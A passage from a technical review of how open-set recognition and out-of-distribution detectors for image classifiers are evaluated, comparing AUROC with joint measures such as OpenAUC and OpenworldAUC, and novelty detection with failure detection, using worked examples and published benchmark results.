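The product column shows what the joint score would be if the detector's mistakes were independent of the classifiers' mistakes. It is within 1.3 points of the reported score in the first eight rows and within 2.1 points on the textures. Ranking the four methods by the product also gives the correct order on both datasets. The reported score is higher than the product in eight of the nine rows, so correctly classified images were also somewhat easier to rank. These systems are much closer to System 1 than to System 2.

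An experiment with GMoP supports the view that such interactions are usually modest. GMoP trains its detector to rank pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that the classifiers are likely to label correctly. Without this weighting, the training optimizes something close to plain AUROC. Hua and colleagues found that removing the weighting lowered the average joint score over eleven datasets from 60.94% to 60.29%. The score fell by almost 2 points on photographs of food but rose slightly on textures.

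### Methods that change places

The errors are much larger if a reader has only the AUROC. Hua and colleagues compared eleven methods on the eleven datasets from the 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues, with the same equal split of classes and 16 images per base class for tuning. The results are averages over five random seeds. The table shows the averages over all datasets for six of the methods, in per cent:

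| Method | AUROC | Harmonic mean of base and new accuracy | Joint pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMoP | 91.08 | 78.24 | 60.94 |
| DeCoOp | 90.68 | 76.10 | 58.77 |
| LoCoOp | 89.87 | 71.44 | 52.62 |
| PromptSRC | 86.20 | 78.83 | 58.21 |
| CoOp | 84.27 | 70.65 | 47.59 |
| CLIP, untuned | 79.62 | 71.55 | 47.83 |

LoCoOp tunes a prompt for detection. It treats background regions of the training images as stand-ins for new classes and learns to separate them from the base classes. PromptSRC aims at accuracy and keeps the tuned model close to the original CLIP so that it can still recognize other classes. LoCoOp's AUROC is 3.7 points higher than PromptSRC's, but its joint score is 5.6 points lower because its classifiers are much weaker.

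The pattern in the average holds on most of the individual datasets. LoCoOp has the higher AUROC on nine of the eleven, and PromptSRC has the higher joint score on eight of those nine. One of the eight reversals, on a collection of general objects, is only 0.15 points and could easily be chance. The largest is on images of human actions, where LoCoOp leads by 6 points on AUROC and trails by 12 on the joint score.

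The eleven methods form 55 pairs. By our count, the method with the higher average AUROC has the lower joint score in 12 of them. The harmonic mean ranks the two methods differently from the joint score in 11, so neither number is clearly the better guide to the whole system. Many of these pairs involve differences of well under a point, but LoCoOp and PromptSRC differ by more.

The rows for Gallop in the earlier table show how such a reversal happens. Gallop, which tunes prompts for both the whole image and its local details, has the highest base accuracy on ImageNet and the flowers dataset, and a higher AUROC than DePT-Kg on both. But it is worse than DePT-Kg at naming new classes, by 5.8 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on the flowers, so its joint score is lower on both.

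A comparison of LoCoOp with untuned CLIP on ImageNet is more puzzling. LoCoOp has a higher AUROC (93.0% against 87.9%) but a lower joint score (45.1% against 47.3%). Its harmonic mean is only 1.5 points lower, which seems too little to offset a 5-point lead in AUROC.

Almost all of LoCoOp's advantage in AUROC comes from pairs in which at least one image would be misclassified anyway. The share of pairs with both images classified correctly is base accuracy × new accuracy. This product is at least the square of the two accuracies' harmonic mean, and close to it when they are similar, which gives about 49% of pairs for CLIP and 47% for LoCoOp. Dividing the joint scores by these shares shows that both detectors rank about 96% of the correctly classified pairs correctly.

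The product of the three numbers also puts the two systems in the wrong order here. With the squared harmonic mean in place of the two accuracies, it is 43.8% for LoCoOp and 43.3% for CLIP. So even a reader with all the separate numbers could pick the weaker system.

These reversals matter only to someone who needs the classifier's labels. An operator who doesn't need them and sends every flagged image to an expert should prefer LoCoOp to untuned CLIP on ImageNet.

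### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

AUROC does not measure the classifier, but this would be mostly harmless if AUROC rose and fell with accuracy, because a high AUROC would then be a sign of a good classifier. The best-known evidence for such a link comes from Vaze and colleagues in 2021. They trained a small network with three methods on the usual open-set benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between base accuracy and AUROC.

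That figure probably overstates the link, because it pools results from different datasets. Digits are easy to classify and to tell from other digits, while 20 everyday categories are hard to classify and to tell from 180 others. These differences in difficulty are enough to produce a high correlation, even if better classifiers on any one dataset were no better at detection.

The ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues avoids this problem. All the networks had the same 1,000 base classes and were tested against two sets of 1,000 new classes, one easy and one hard to distinguish from the base classes. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one, where accuracy accounts for only about 40% of the variation in AUROC (0.63 squared). Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer did not fit the pattern, but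 it had been trained on some of the supposedly new classes at an earlier stage.

Vaze and colleagues also tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. They trained an ordinary network for longer, altered the training images in more ways, and used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others. They also changed the detector score from the largest softmax probability to the largest raw score. This simple system reached the best published results on four of six benchmarks, matching or beating methods designed for open-set recognition. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation that improving the classifier improves detection, although part of the gain came from changing the score.

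Their theoretical explanation relies on calibration. Classifiers with a lower test error should also be better calibrated, so their confidence should be low on the images they are likely to get wrong. If it is also low on new images, better classifiers will be better detectors. But that condition is an assumption, because calibration concerns only base images. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on them and still be very confident about something it has never seen, as the digit network was about random noise.

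Later work accepts the finding but qualifies it. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of ordinary classifiers to their training, which shapes the features a network extracts from an image. If the images of each class form a compact group far from the other groups, the classes are easy to tell apart and leave more room between them for new images. Bahavan and colleagues adjusted label smoothing separately for each training image and generally improved accuracy, AUROC and a joint measure together, by up to 4.7%.

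They also point out that post-processors are an exception. A post-processor computes a new detector score from the output of an already trained network. It can separate base from new images better, but it does not improve the network's accuracy.

In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be by testing every combination of five training methods and five post-processors on small datasets and on three selections of ImageNet classes. On the middle selection, an ordinary network had a base accuracy of 74.0%. Its AUROC was 80.1% with the largest softmax probability as the score. With GHOST, which compares an image's features with those typical of the predicted class, the AUROC rose to 88.9% but the accuracy was unchanged. The higher AUROC therefore does not indicate a better classifier.

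The five training methods provide a further test. Two of them, ordinary training and ARPL, use only base images. ARPL learns a point for each class that represents everything outside it. The other three methods also train on images from extra classes, as stand-ins for new ones. One adds an extra output for the stand-ins. Outlier Exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the base classes for stand-ins. Objectosphere does the same, and also pushes the features of stand-ins towards zero while keeping those of base images large.

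The next table shows the selection of ImageNet classes in which the stand-ins and the new classes are most similar to the base classes. The detector score is the largest softmax probability throughout. These systems do not name new images, so the joint pair score requires a correct name only for the base image. (Van den Bergh and colleagues report it as the area under a curve.)

| Training method | Base accuracy | AUROC | Joint pair score |
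|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL | 86.5% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Extra output | 85.6% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| Objectosphere | 84.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 84.6% | 87.5% | 77.7% |

On this selection, the more accurate classifiers tend to be worse detectors, with a correlation between accuracy and AUROC of −0.93, calculated from the table. ARPL has the lowest AUROC but the highest joint score. The correlation is 0.67 on the selection where the stand-ins look least like the base classes, and 0.33 on the middle one. These correlations are rough, because each comes from only five networks whose accuracies differ by at most 3 points, but they don't support using AUROC to judge a classifier's quality.

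Van den Bergh and colleagues call the cause magnitude collapse. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere train the network to produce small feature values for the stand-ins. If some stand-ins look like a base class, that class's features shrink too, and the network loses information it needs to tell the class from others. Overall separation between base and new images remains good because only some base classes are affected. On the hardest ImageNet selection, differences in feature size explained up to 38% of the variation between base classes in how often the system accepted and correctly named their images.

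They reproduced the problem with handwritten characters, using the ten digits as base classes and the letters a to m as stand-ins. The letters "i" and "l" can look just like a 1. With Objectosphere, the system accepted and correctly named between 58.1% and 88.7% of the ones, depending on the post-processor, compared with at least 97.7% of the digits other than 1 and 9. With ordinary training, it got at least 94.1% of the ones right. With the extra output, which van den Bergh and colleagues recommend as a remedy, it still got only 67.0% of the ones right when used with the least suitable post-processor.

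This did not show up on small benchmarks. On one with four base classes, the extra output raised AUROC from 91.6% to 98.4%, while accuracy rose only from 97.1% to 97.7%. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere did about equally well there. Vaze and colleagues found their correlation of 0.95 on benchmarks of the same kind.

The prompt-tuning results also fit this pattern. In the rows for ImageNet and the flowers, Gallop and DePT-Kg have the highest base accuracies, but GMoP and DeCoOp, which train dedicated detectors, have the highest AUROCs. Accuracy and AUROC seem to rise together when researchers train the same kind of network better and take the detector score from it, but one can rise without the other when they work on detection directly, with a post-processor, stand-in images or a separate detector. New methods usually work on detection directly, so a higher AUROC for such a method is weak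 evidence about its classifier. Vaze and colleagues' result also concerns only base accuracy, not how well a system names new classes.

### Finding the part that fails

A better defence of AUROC is that it is meant to measure only the detector, which helps show which part of a system needs work. Suppose a system that classifies inputs from both the base and new groups has a joint pair score of 0.80. It may have perfect classifiers and a detector with an AUROC of 0.80, or it may have a perfect detector, a base accuracy of 80% and a new accuracy of 100%. The joint score can't distinguish the first case, which needs a better detector, from the second, which needs a better base classifier.

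The critics of AUROC agree with this. Hua and colleagues recommend looking at AUROC, base accuracy and new accuracy separately when the joint score is low, which is how they found that Gallop's weakness is naming new classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues warn against relying only on joint measures, which are harder to interpret. They needed the separate numbers to discover magnitude collapse. When the joint score dropped, AUROC was still high but accuracy had fallen, so they looked for damage to the classifier.

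Accepting this defence means giving up the claim that AUROC can rank complete systems. It also means that authors must always report accuracy, for both groups if the system has to classify inputs from both, because AUROC evaluates only the detector.

Even as a way to choose a detector, AUROC has a limitation. One might think that once the classifier is fixed, the detector with the higher AUROC must give the better system. The two systems with four images already show that this can fail, because they share their classifiers. It also happens with real networks. For the ordinary network on the hardest ImageNet selection, van den Bergh and colleagues report these results:

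| Detector score | Base accuracy | AUROC | Joint pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 85.7% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Largest raw score | 85.7% | 87.7% | 77.9% |

The largest raw score has an AUROC 1.3 points higher than the softmax probability, but its joint score is slightly lower. The joint score is the part of AUROC that comes from correctly ordered pairs in which the base image gets the right name. The rest comes from correctly ordered pairs in which the base image gets a wrong name, and these contribute 8.3 points with the softmax probability and 9.8 points with the raw score.

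The network misnames 14.3% of the base images. Dividing by this share gives the AUROC for these images alone, which is about 58% with the softmax probability and about 69% with the raw score. For the correctly named images, it is 91% with either score. The raw score is therefore better only at recognising that misnamed images belong to some base class. The user still gets a wrong name if the system accepts such an image, and is wrongly told that the object is new if the system rejects it.

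## Detecting new inputs and detecting wrong answers

The raw score in the last example beat the softmax probability only on base images that the classifier misclassifies. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether the user wants to detect inputs from new classes or answers that may be wrong. Researchers use AUROC for both tasks, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their softmax score on both in the same paper.

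The first task is novelty detection and the second is failure detection. They differ in which inputs are positive, meaning the ones a detector should flag:

| Task | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | New samples | All base samples |
| Failure detection on base samples only | Misclassified base samples | Correctly classified base samples |
| Failure detection on a mixed test set | New samples and misclassified base samples | Correctly classified base samples |

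The last row applies to a system without the second classifier h, so every answer to a new sample is wrong. With h, the system classifies some new samples correctly, and these move to the negative group.

Failure AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half.

### Two detectors for one classifier

Suppose there are 100 new samples and 100 base samples, and the classifier misclassifies 20 of the base samples. Detector A ranks every base sample above every new one, but orders the base samples randomly among themselves. Detector B ranks the 80 correctly classified base samples highest, then the new samples, then the 20 misclassified base samples.

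| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty AUROC | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answers if the system accepts the top 80 | about 16 | 0 |
| Wrong answers if the system accepts the top 100 | 20 | 20 |

Detector A has a perfect novelty AUROC, but a fifth of the answers it lets through are wrong. Detector B has a lower novelty AUROC, but its top 80 samples all get right answers. If the system accepts 100 samples, either detector lets through 20 wrong answers, because there are only 80 right ones. The wrong answers come from misclassified base samples with A and from new samples with B.

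The two measures differ in which pairs they include. Both include the 8,000 pairs of a correctly named base sample and a new sample, all of which both detectors order correctly. Novelty AUROC also includes the 2,000 pairs of a misnamed base sample and a new sample. Failure AUROC excludes these because the classifier's answers for both samples are wrong, and instead includes the 1,600 pairs of a correctly named base sample and a misnamed one.

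Ranking correctly named base samples first, then misnamed ones, then new ones would give a perfect score on both measures. So a detector can do both tasks perfectly, but a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. Even with this order, a user would need two thresholds, one after the 80th sample to avoid wrong answers and one after the 100th to find the new samples.

A is the better detector for finding new classes. For example, the operator of a food classifier may want to collect photographs of dishes that are missing from its classes and add them. A's bottom 100 samples are those photographs, while B's bottom 100 include 20 photographs of dishes that are already among the classes and leave out 20 of dishes that are missing. In a system with h, A and B give the same number of correct labels at the best threshold. B sends the 20 misnamed base samples to the wrong classifier,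 but they would get a wrong name from either classifier, as in the four-image example.

### The error rate is a class ratio

Failure AUROC, like novelty AUROC, does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, even though its labels come from the classifier. In failure detection the two classes are wrong and right answers, so the class ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The classifier's accuracy determines this ratio, and AUROC does not depend on the ratio.

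Suppose one classifier makes 5 errors in 100 answers and has a failure AUROC of 0.80, while another makes 40 errors and has a failure AUROC of 0.90. A user who accepts every answer gets eight times as many errors from the second classifier, despite its higher failure AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the second classifier must reject about two thirds of its answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. The first has that error rate without rejecting anything, and if it also rejected two thirds of its answers, its error rate would fall to about 0.9%.

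High accuracy also makes failure AUROC harder to measure. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 with 5 wrong and 95 right answers, and 0.035 with 40 wrong and 60 right. The gap between 0.80 and 0.90 could therefore be due to chance.

The comparison has a further problem when the positives are wrong answers. Which answers are wrong depends on the classifier, so two classifiers have different sets of positives even if they receive the same images. Novelty detection does not have this problem because whether an image shows a new class does not depend on the classifier.

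For example, suppose six images have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A classifier that is wrong only about the image at 0.7 has a failure AUROC of 0.40, because only two of the five right answers score higher than the wrong one. A second classifier gives the same scores but is also wrong about the images at 0.5 and 0.4. The right answer now scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of right and wrong answers, so the failure AUROC is 0.89. The second classifier makes two more mistakes, but its failure AUROC is more than twice as high because those mistakes have the two lowest scores and are easy to detect.

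Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe this problem and found it in published results. ConfidNet adds a small network to a classifier and trains it to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Its inventors reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100:

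| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Average error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 6.7% |

The last column averages over all thresholds. ConfidNet has the higher failure AUROC, but averaging the outputs also makes the classifier more accurate, so the user gets fewer wrong answers. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-10, by a much smaller margin.

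### The case for failure detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that novelty is only a stand-in for what safety requires. They consider monitors for systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, which should discard a wrong prediction before it causes harm. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The purpose of a monitor is to catch the classifier's errors.
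2. Researchers use unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for errors, because they expect a network to do well on data like its training data and badly on other data.
3. The proxy fails in two ways. A network makes errors on familiar inputs, and it can be right about unfamiliar ones.
4. Test sets have labels, so anyone can check directly which predictions are wrong, and there is no need for a proxy.

They name the direct task "out-of-model-scope detection", where the scope of a model is the set of inputs it classifies correctly.

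To test the proxy, they simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels to reject every unfamiliar input and accept every familiar one. They used three base datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and two network designs. In the 18 experiments where the unfamiliar inputs were new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. Detector A is also perfect in this sense, and it catches 100 of 120 errors, or 83%.

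This share depends on the class ratio, so it can be much lower in use. A perfect novelty detector catches all the errors on new samples and none of those on base samples. For a classifier that misnames 5% of base samples, we can calculate the share of errors caught:

| New samples per 100 base samples | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 1 | 17% |

If new inputs are rare, most errors are ordinary mistakes on base samples, and even a detector with an AUROC of 1 misses them.

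Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy's second failure, rejecting right answers, cannot happen with new classes in a system without h. It happens when the class is familiar but the picture has changed. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The wrong answers can be identified at every step, although it is unclear at which step the images stop being "in-distribution".

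They also compared six monitors across 54 combinations of test data and network, and the results differed between the two tasks. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such clear lead in catching unfamiliar inputs. Two thirds of the combinations used altered or deliberately manipulated images, so this comparison is weaker evidence about new classes than the simulation is.

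The results of Jaeger and colleagues include a more direct comparison. They tested two detector scores with vision transformers, a type of image network. One is the largest softmax probability. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class centre, taking into account how the features vary. All figures are AUROCs in per cent:

| Base classes | New classes | Wrong answers: softmax | Wrong answers: distance | New classes: softmax | New classes: distance |
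|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| House-number digits | Digits left out of training | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

In every row, the distance is better at detecting new classes and the softmax probability is better at detecting wrong answers. On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, the distance was worse at both. The pattern in the table agrees with several studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), a paper on classifiers that combine several kinds of input. In those studies, methods optimised for out-of-distribution detection generally did worse at failure detection.

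Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that consistently beat the simple softmax scores at preventing undetected errors across all their datasets and types of change. Out-of-distribution detection methods did best mainly when the new images came from an entirely different dataset.

They also found that rounding can lower the softmax score's AUROC. A confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores many of them as exactly 1, which creates ties. On CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC of a vision transformer was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but 85.9% with the usual 32-bit ones. A new method could therefore appear to beat the softmax score only because of rounding.

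Jaeger and colleagues object that the stated aim of many papers on out-of-distribution detection is to prevent classifier errors, but their tests measure how well a method separates new samples from base samples. A detector is then scored as correct when it accepts a base sample that the classifier misclassifies. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the labels used to score the detector should instead record whether the classifier was wrong.

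For tests that focus on new classes, they propose leaving misclassified base samples out of the ranking. In the example with detectors A and B, this leaves only the 8,000 pairs that both measures share, and both detectors score 1.0. B no longer loses points for rejecting wrong answers, but the score also no longer shows that A accepts them, so a separate test on base samples is still needed.

### The opposite criticism

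Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, start from the same difference between the tasks but draw the opposite conclusion. They take novelty detection as the goal and criticize the detectors for not measuring whether an input comes from a different distribution. A softmax score measures how uncertain the model is about which base class to choose, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are.

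A network can be uncertain about base images and confident about new ones. For example, it may reasonably be uncertain about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC of confidence-based scores was about 0.6. New images of striped textures got much the same confidence scores as base images, so detection was close to chance. Over 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of base images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

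A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The task did not require distinguishing cats from dogs, and the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

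More training does not remove the problem. A linear classifier fitted to the features of both the base and new classes, with the correct labels, gives an estimate of the best AUROC that any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect when the new classes were similar to the base classes. This is not a strict limit, because a non-linear classifier might do better. But ordinary detectors, which have no examples of the new classes, did considerably worse.

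One of their experiments also shows why the choice of task matters. They tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence scores missed more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, another dataset for the same task, which is a clear failure of out-of-distribution detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of the examples correctly, and a user who cares only about right answers would not want a detector to reject those.

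If Li and colleagues are right, a low novelty AUROC is useful because it shows that a confidence score is a poor substitute for a novelty detector. Guérin and Jaeger would instead change the labels used to compute the AUROC. The two positions are compatible because they concern different goals.

Existing detectors do more than find misclassified samples. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined this with 56 networks and 21 detection methods. The detectors were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers on base images, but they could separate new images from misclassified base images. Networks that made new images easy to tell from correctly classified base images also tended to make them easy to tell from misclassified ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. These results are averages over all the methods, so they do not contradict the finding that the softmax probability alone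 detects wrong answers well.

### Each task has its own best score

Paplhám and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect such disagreements. The best score for novelty detection is the likelihood ratio between new and base samples, which does not depend on the classifier. The best score for withholding unreliable answers is the expected loss of the answer, which is the probability that the answer is wrong when all errors count equally.

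They also consider a third quantity, regret, the part of the expected loss that a perfect classifier would avoid. Suppose 55% of people say that a blurry photograph shows a cat and 45% say that it shows a dog. A classifier that answers "cat" has a 45% chance of being wrong, but its regret is zero because no other answer would be better. If it answers "dog", its chance of being wrong is 55% and its regret is 10 percentage points. The photograph is equally familiar in both cases, so a novelty detector should give it the same score.

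Researchers often use out-of-distribution detection to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. Paplhám and colleagues argue that common estimates of this kind actually estimate regret, and they checked whether the two tasks favour the same methods. Measuring regret requires knowing how people disagree about each image, so they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They ranked fourteen methods by each task and compared the rankings:

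| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10H | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 |
| Regret and withholding unreliable answers | 0.96 |
| Regret and detecting similar new classes | 0.18 |
| Regret and detecting very different new images | 0.04 |

The ranking by regret hardly changes from one training run to the next, so unstable results do not explain its low correlations with novelty detection. In the table, withholding unreliable answers has a correlation of 0.96 with regret, and novelty detection has a correlation of 0.18 with regret. The correlation between withholding and novelty detection therefore cannot exceed about 0.45, even for similar new classes.

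The size of the disagreement varies. On a dataset with many age estimates for each face, the rankings by regret and novelty detection had correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. A ranking of fourteen methods also gives only a rough estimate of how two tasks relate in general. The theory does not depend on these figures, and it supports the recommendation of Paplhám and colleagues that researchers state which decision an uncertainty estimate should inform.

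### Novelty as a goal in itself

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that a right answer to an unfamiliar input may be luck. A classifier h that guesses between "wind farm" and "train railway" will be right half the time, and a test for failures counts each lucky guess as an answer the detector should have accepted. This is a problem for a single input, but less so for a large test set. The best score for failure detection is the probability of an error, which is high for a guess between two names, so a good failure detector would also give such inputs high risk scores, provided that the test set contains enough of them.

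A better reason is that some users need to know that an input is unfamiliar, whatever the classifier says about it. A biologist looking for undescribed species has less use for a list that mixes them with blurry pictures of common species. The two kinds of error also need different fixes. If a classifier often mislabels a base class, its developers need better training data for that class, but if it receives inputs from a new class, they need to add that class to its list. A failure detector does not distinguish between these cases. Jaeger and colleagues accept novelty labels for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no classification errors to count.

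Novelty labels also stay valid when developers replace the classifier, as long as the base classes stay the same. But the ideal failure detector changes with the classifier, as Guérin and colleagues note.

Users who need both kinds of information can use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first compares a novelty score with one threshold and then, if the input seems familiar, compares a confidence score with another. They illustrate the need for both scores with two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of some training images into others. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as new, but its confidence scores were less useful for preventing errors on base images. Adding a novelty score to the softmax probability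 helped clearly when the new images looked very different from the base classes, but only marginally when they looked similar.

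## Measures that score detection and classification together

The simplest way to score a whole system is to adapt an ordinary classification measure to test sets that include new samples. The open-set F-score does this for systems without h. For each base class, it combines the share of images given that class name that belong to the class with the share of the class's images that get the right name. A new sample affects the score only if the system accepts it, because it then counts as an image wrongly given a base class's name.

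Two systems can have the same F-score even when one handles more images correctly. Suppose a system correctly flags a photograph of a wind farm as new, but accepts a cathedral, a known class, as "arrival gate". A second system accepts the wind farm as "arrival gate" and flags the cathedral as new. Each system wrongly labels one image "arrival gate" and fails to label the cathedral correctly, so their F-scores are equal. But the first system handles one of the two images correctly and the second handles neither. *OpenAUC* repeats this swap to prove that a system can often accept every new sample and keep its F-score.

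The paper's tests on bird photographs show a similar weakness. They used three groups of new species, ranked by how hard they are to distinguish from the base species. An ordinary network's AUROC fell from 79.7% on the easiest group to 66.9% on the hardest, but its F-score at the best threshold fell only from 67.4% to 66.6%.

### The OSCR curve and the area under it

Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed a different approach in 2018, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which they adapted from a curve used in face recognition. Like the ROC curve, it covers all thresholds. At each threshold t, it plots two shares:

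- horizontally, the share of new samples that the system accepts (r above t)
- vertically, the share of base samples that the system accepts and names correctly

Papers usually label the horizontal axis of an OSCR curve "FPR", meaning the share of new samples that the system fails to flag, or 1 − TPR. So far, FPR has meant the share of base samples that the system wrongly flags. "Correct classification rate at an FPR of 1%" therefore describes a system that flags 99% of the new samples.

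The six-sample example has base samples at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and new samples at 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that g misnames only the base sample at 0.8. Lowering the threshold gives these points:

| Threshold t | Sample added to the accepted ones | New samples accepted | Base samples accepted and correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | base, 0.9 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | base, 0.8 (misnamed) | 0 | 1/4 |
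| 0.6 | new, 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | base, 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | base, 0.4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| below 0.3 | new, 0.3 | 1 | 3/4 |

The curve ends at a height of 3/4, the base accuracy, because accepting every input does not correct the classifier's mistakes. The area under it is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2.

This area is OpenAUC. Earlier researchers had estimated it from histograms, and the original curve took the classifier's own probability as the detector score. *OpenAUC* allows any detector score and proves that the area is a probability about pairs:

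OpenAUC = P(g names the base sample correctly and r(base) > r(new))

As with AUROC, the area is a share of pairs, here those in which the base sample has the right name and outscores the new sample. Each new sample moves the curve right by 1/N, and the height there is the share of base samples that meet both conditions for that new sample. In the example, six of the eight pairs are in order, but two of those six contain the misnamed sample at 0.8. That leaves four, so the area is 4/8, or 1/2. The joint pair scores that van den Bergh and colleagues report for their ImageNet networks are areas of this kind.

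### OpenworldAUC

OpenAUC does not test the second classifier, h. Hua and colleagues therefore use a curve with different axes. The miss rate is the share of base samples that the system either flags or misnames. The hit rate is the share of new samples that it flags and names correctly. OpenworldAUC is the area under the curve of hit rate against miss rate:

OpenworldAUC = ∫ hit(t) d miss(t)

The pair form follows in four steps:

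1. The system misses a base sample if g misnames it, whatever its score, or if g would name it correctly but the detector flags it. So miss(t) = P(g wrong) + P(g right and r(base) ≤ t).
2. The first term does not depend on t. As t rises, the miss rate therefore grows only when t passes a base sample that g names correctly.
3. When t passes such a sample, the hit rate is the share of new samples that score no higher than it and that h names correctly.
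4. Adding up these heights over all correctly named base samples gives the share of base-new pairs that meet all three conditions.

Leaving ties aside, the result is

OpenworldAUC = P(g right and h right and r(base) > r(new))

If h misnames the new sample at 0.7 in the example, the miss rate starts at 1/4 because g misnames one base sample, and the hit rate is 1/2 from there to the right edge. The area is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Counting pairs also gives 3/8, since only the new sample at 0.3 is named correctly, and three correctly named base samples score higher than it.

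Nobody needs to draw the curve to compute the measure. Hua and colleagues first move every misnamed sample to the wrong end of the ranking, so that it loses all its pairs. A misnamed base sample gets a score below every new sample, and a misnamed new sample gets a score above every base sample. They then compute an ordinary AUROC:

| Sample | Score | Right name? | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|
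| base | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| base | 0.8 | no | 0.29 |
| base | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 |
| base | 0.4 | yes | 0.4 |
| new | 0.7 | no | 0.91 |
| new | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 |

The AUROC of the changed scores is 3/8. For OpenAUC, only the misnamed base sample's score changes, and the result is 4/8. Standard software can therefore compute both measures. It adds half a point for each tied pair, unlike the two definitions, so the results differ slightly if many correctly named samples share a score.

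### Which measures depend on the class ratio

The computation also shows why the class ratio does not affect either measure. Each measure is an AUROC computed after moving the misnamed samples, and whether a sample is named correctly does not depend on how many other samples there are. As with AUROC, this holds only if the mix of classes within each group stays fixed and the detector and classifiers treat each sample separately.

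In the experiment with TCP on textures, Hua and colleagues varied the class ratio from 0.1 to 10. OpenworldAUC stayed between 35.4% and 38.6%, while overall accuracy ranged from 41% to 68%. OpenworldAUC was lowest at a ratio of 0.1, where few new images remained and h happened to classify only 52.5% of them correctly, compared with 55.8% in the full set. Chance can therefore affect OpenworldAUC through the accuracies as well as through the ranking. Hua and colleagues also tested GMoP on five datasets with five times as many base as new samples, and then with the proportions reversed. Its scores differed by less than 0.6 points between the two.

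Measures that count correct decisions at one threshold need a weight for each group. For a system without h, they have the form

accuracy at t = (1 − w) × share of base samples accepted and correctly named + w × TPR

A weighted average can combine accuracy on known samples with accuracy on new samples, where w is the weight on the new ones. If w is the share of new samples in the test set, this average is overall accuracy, which changes with the class ratio. A fixed w removes the effect. Van den Bergh and colleagues report a measure of this type, operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which they describe as weighting known and unknown samples equally. How a researcher sets the weight therefore determines whether an OOSA figure depends on the class ratio.

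### Selective risk and coverage

Selective risk is the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and it may be the measure that matters most to a user who acts on its answers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

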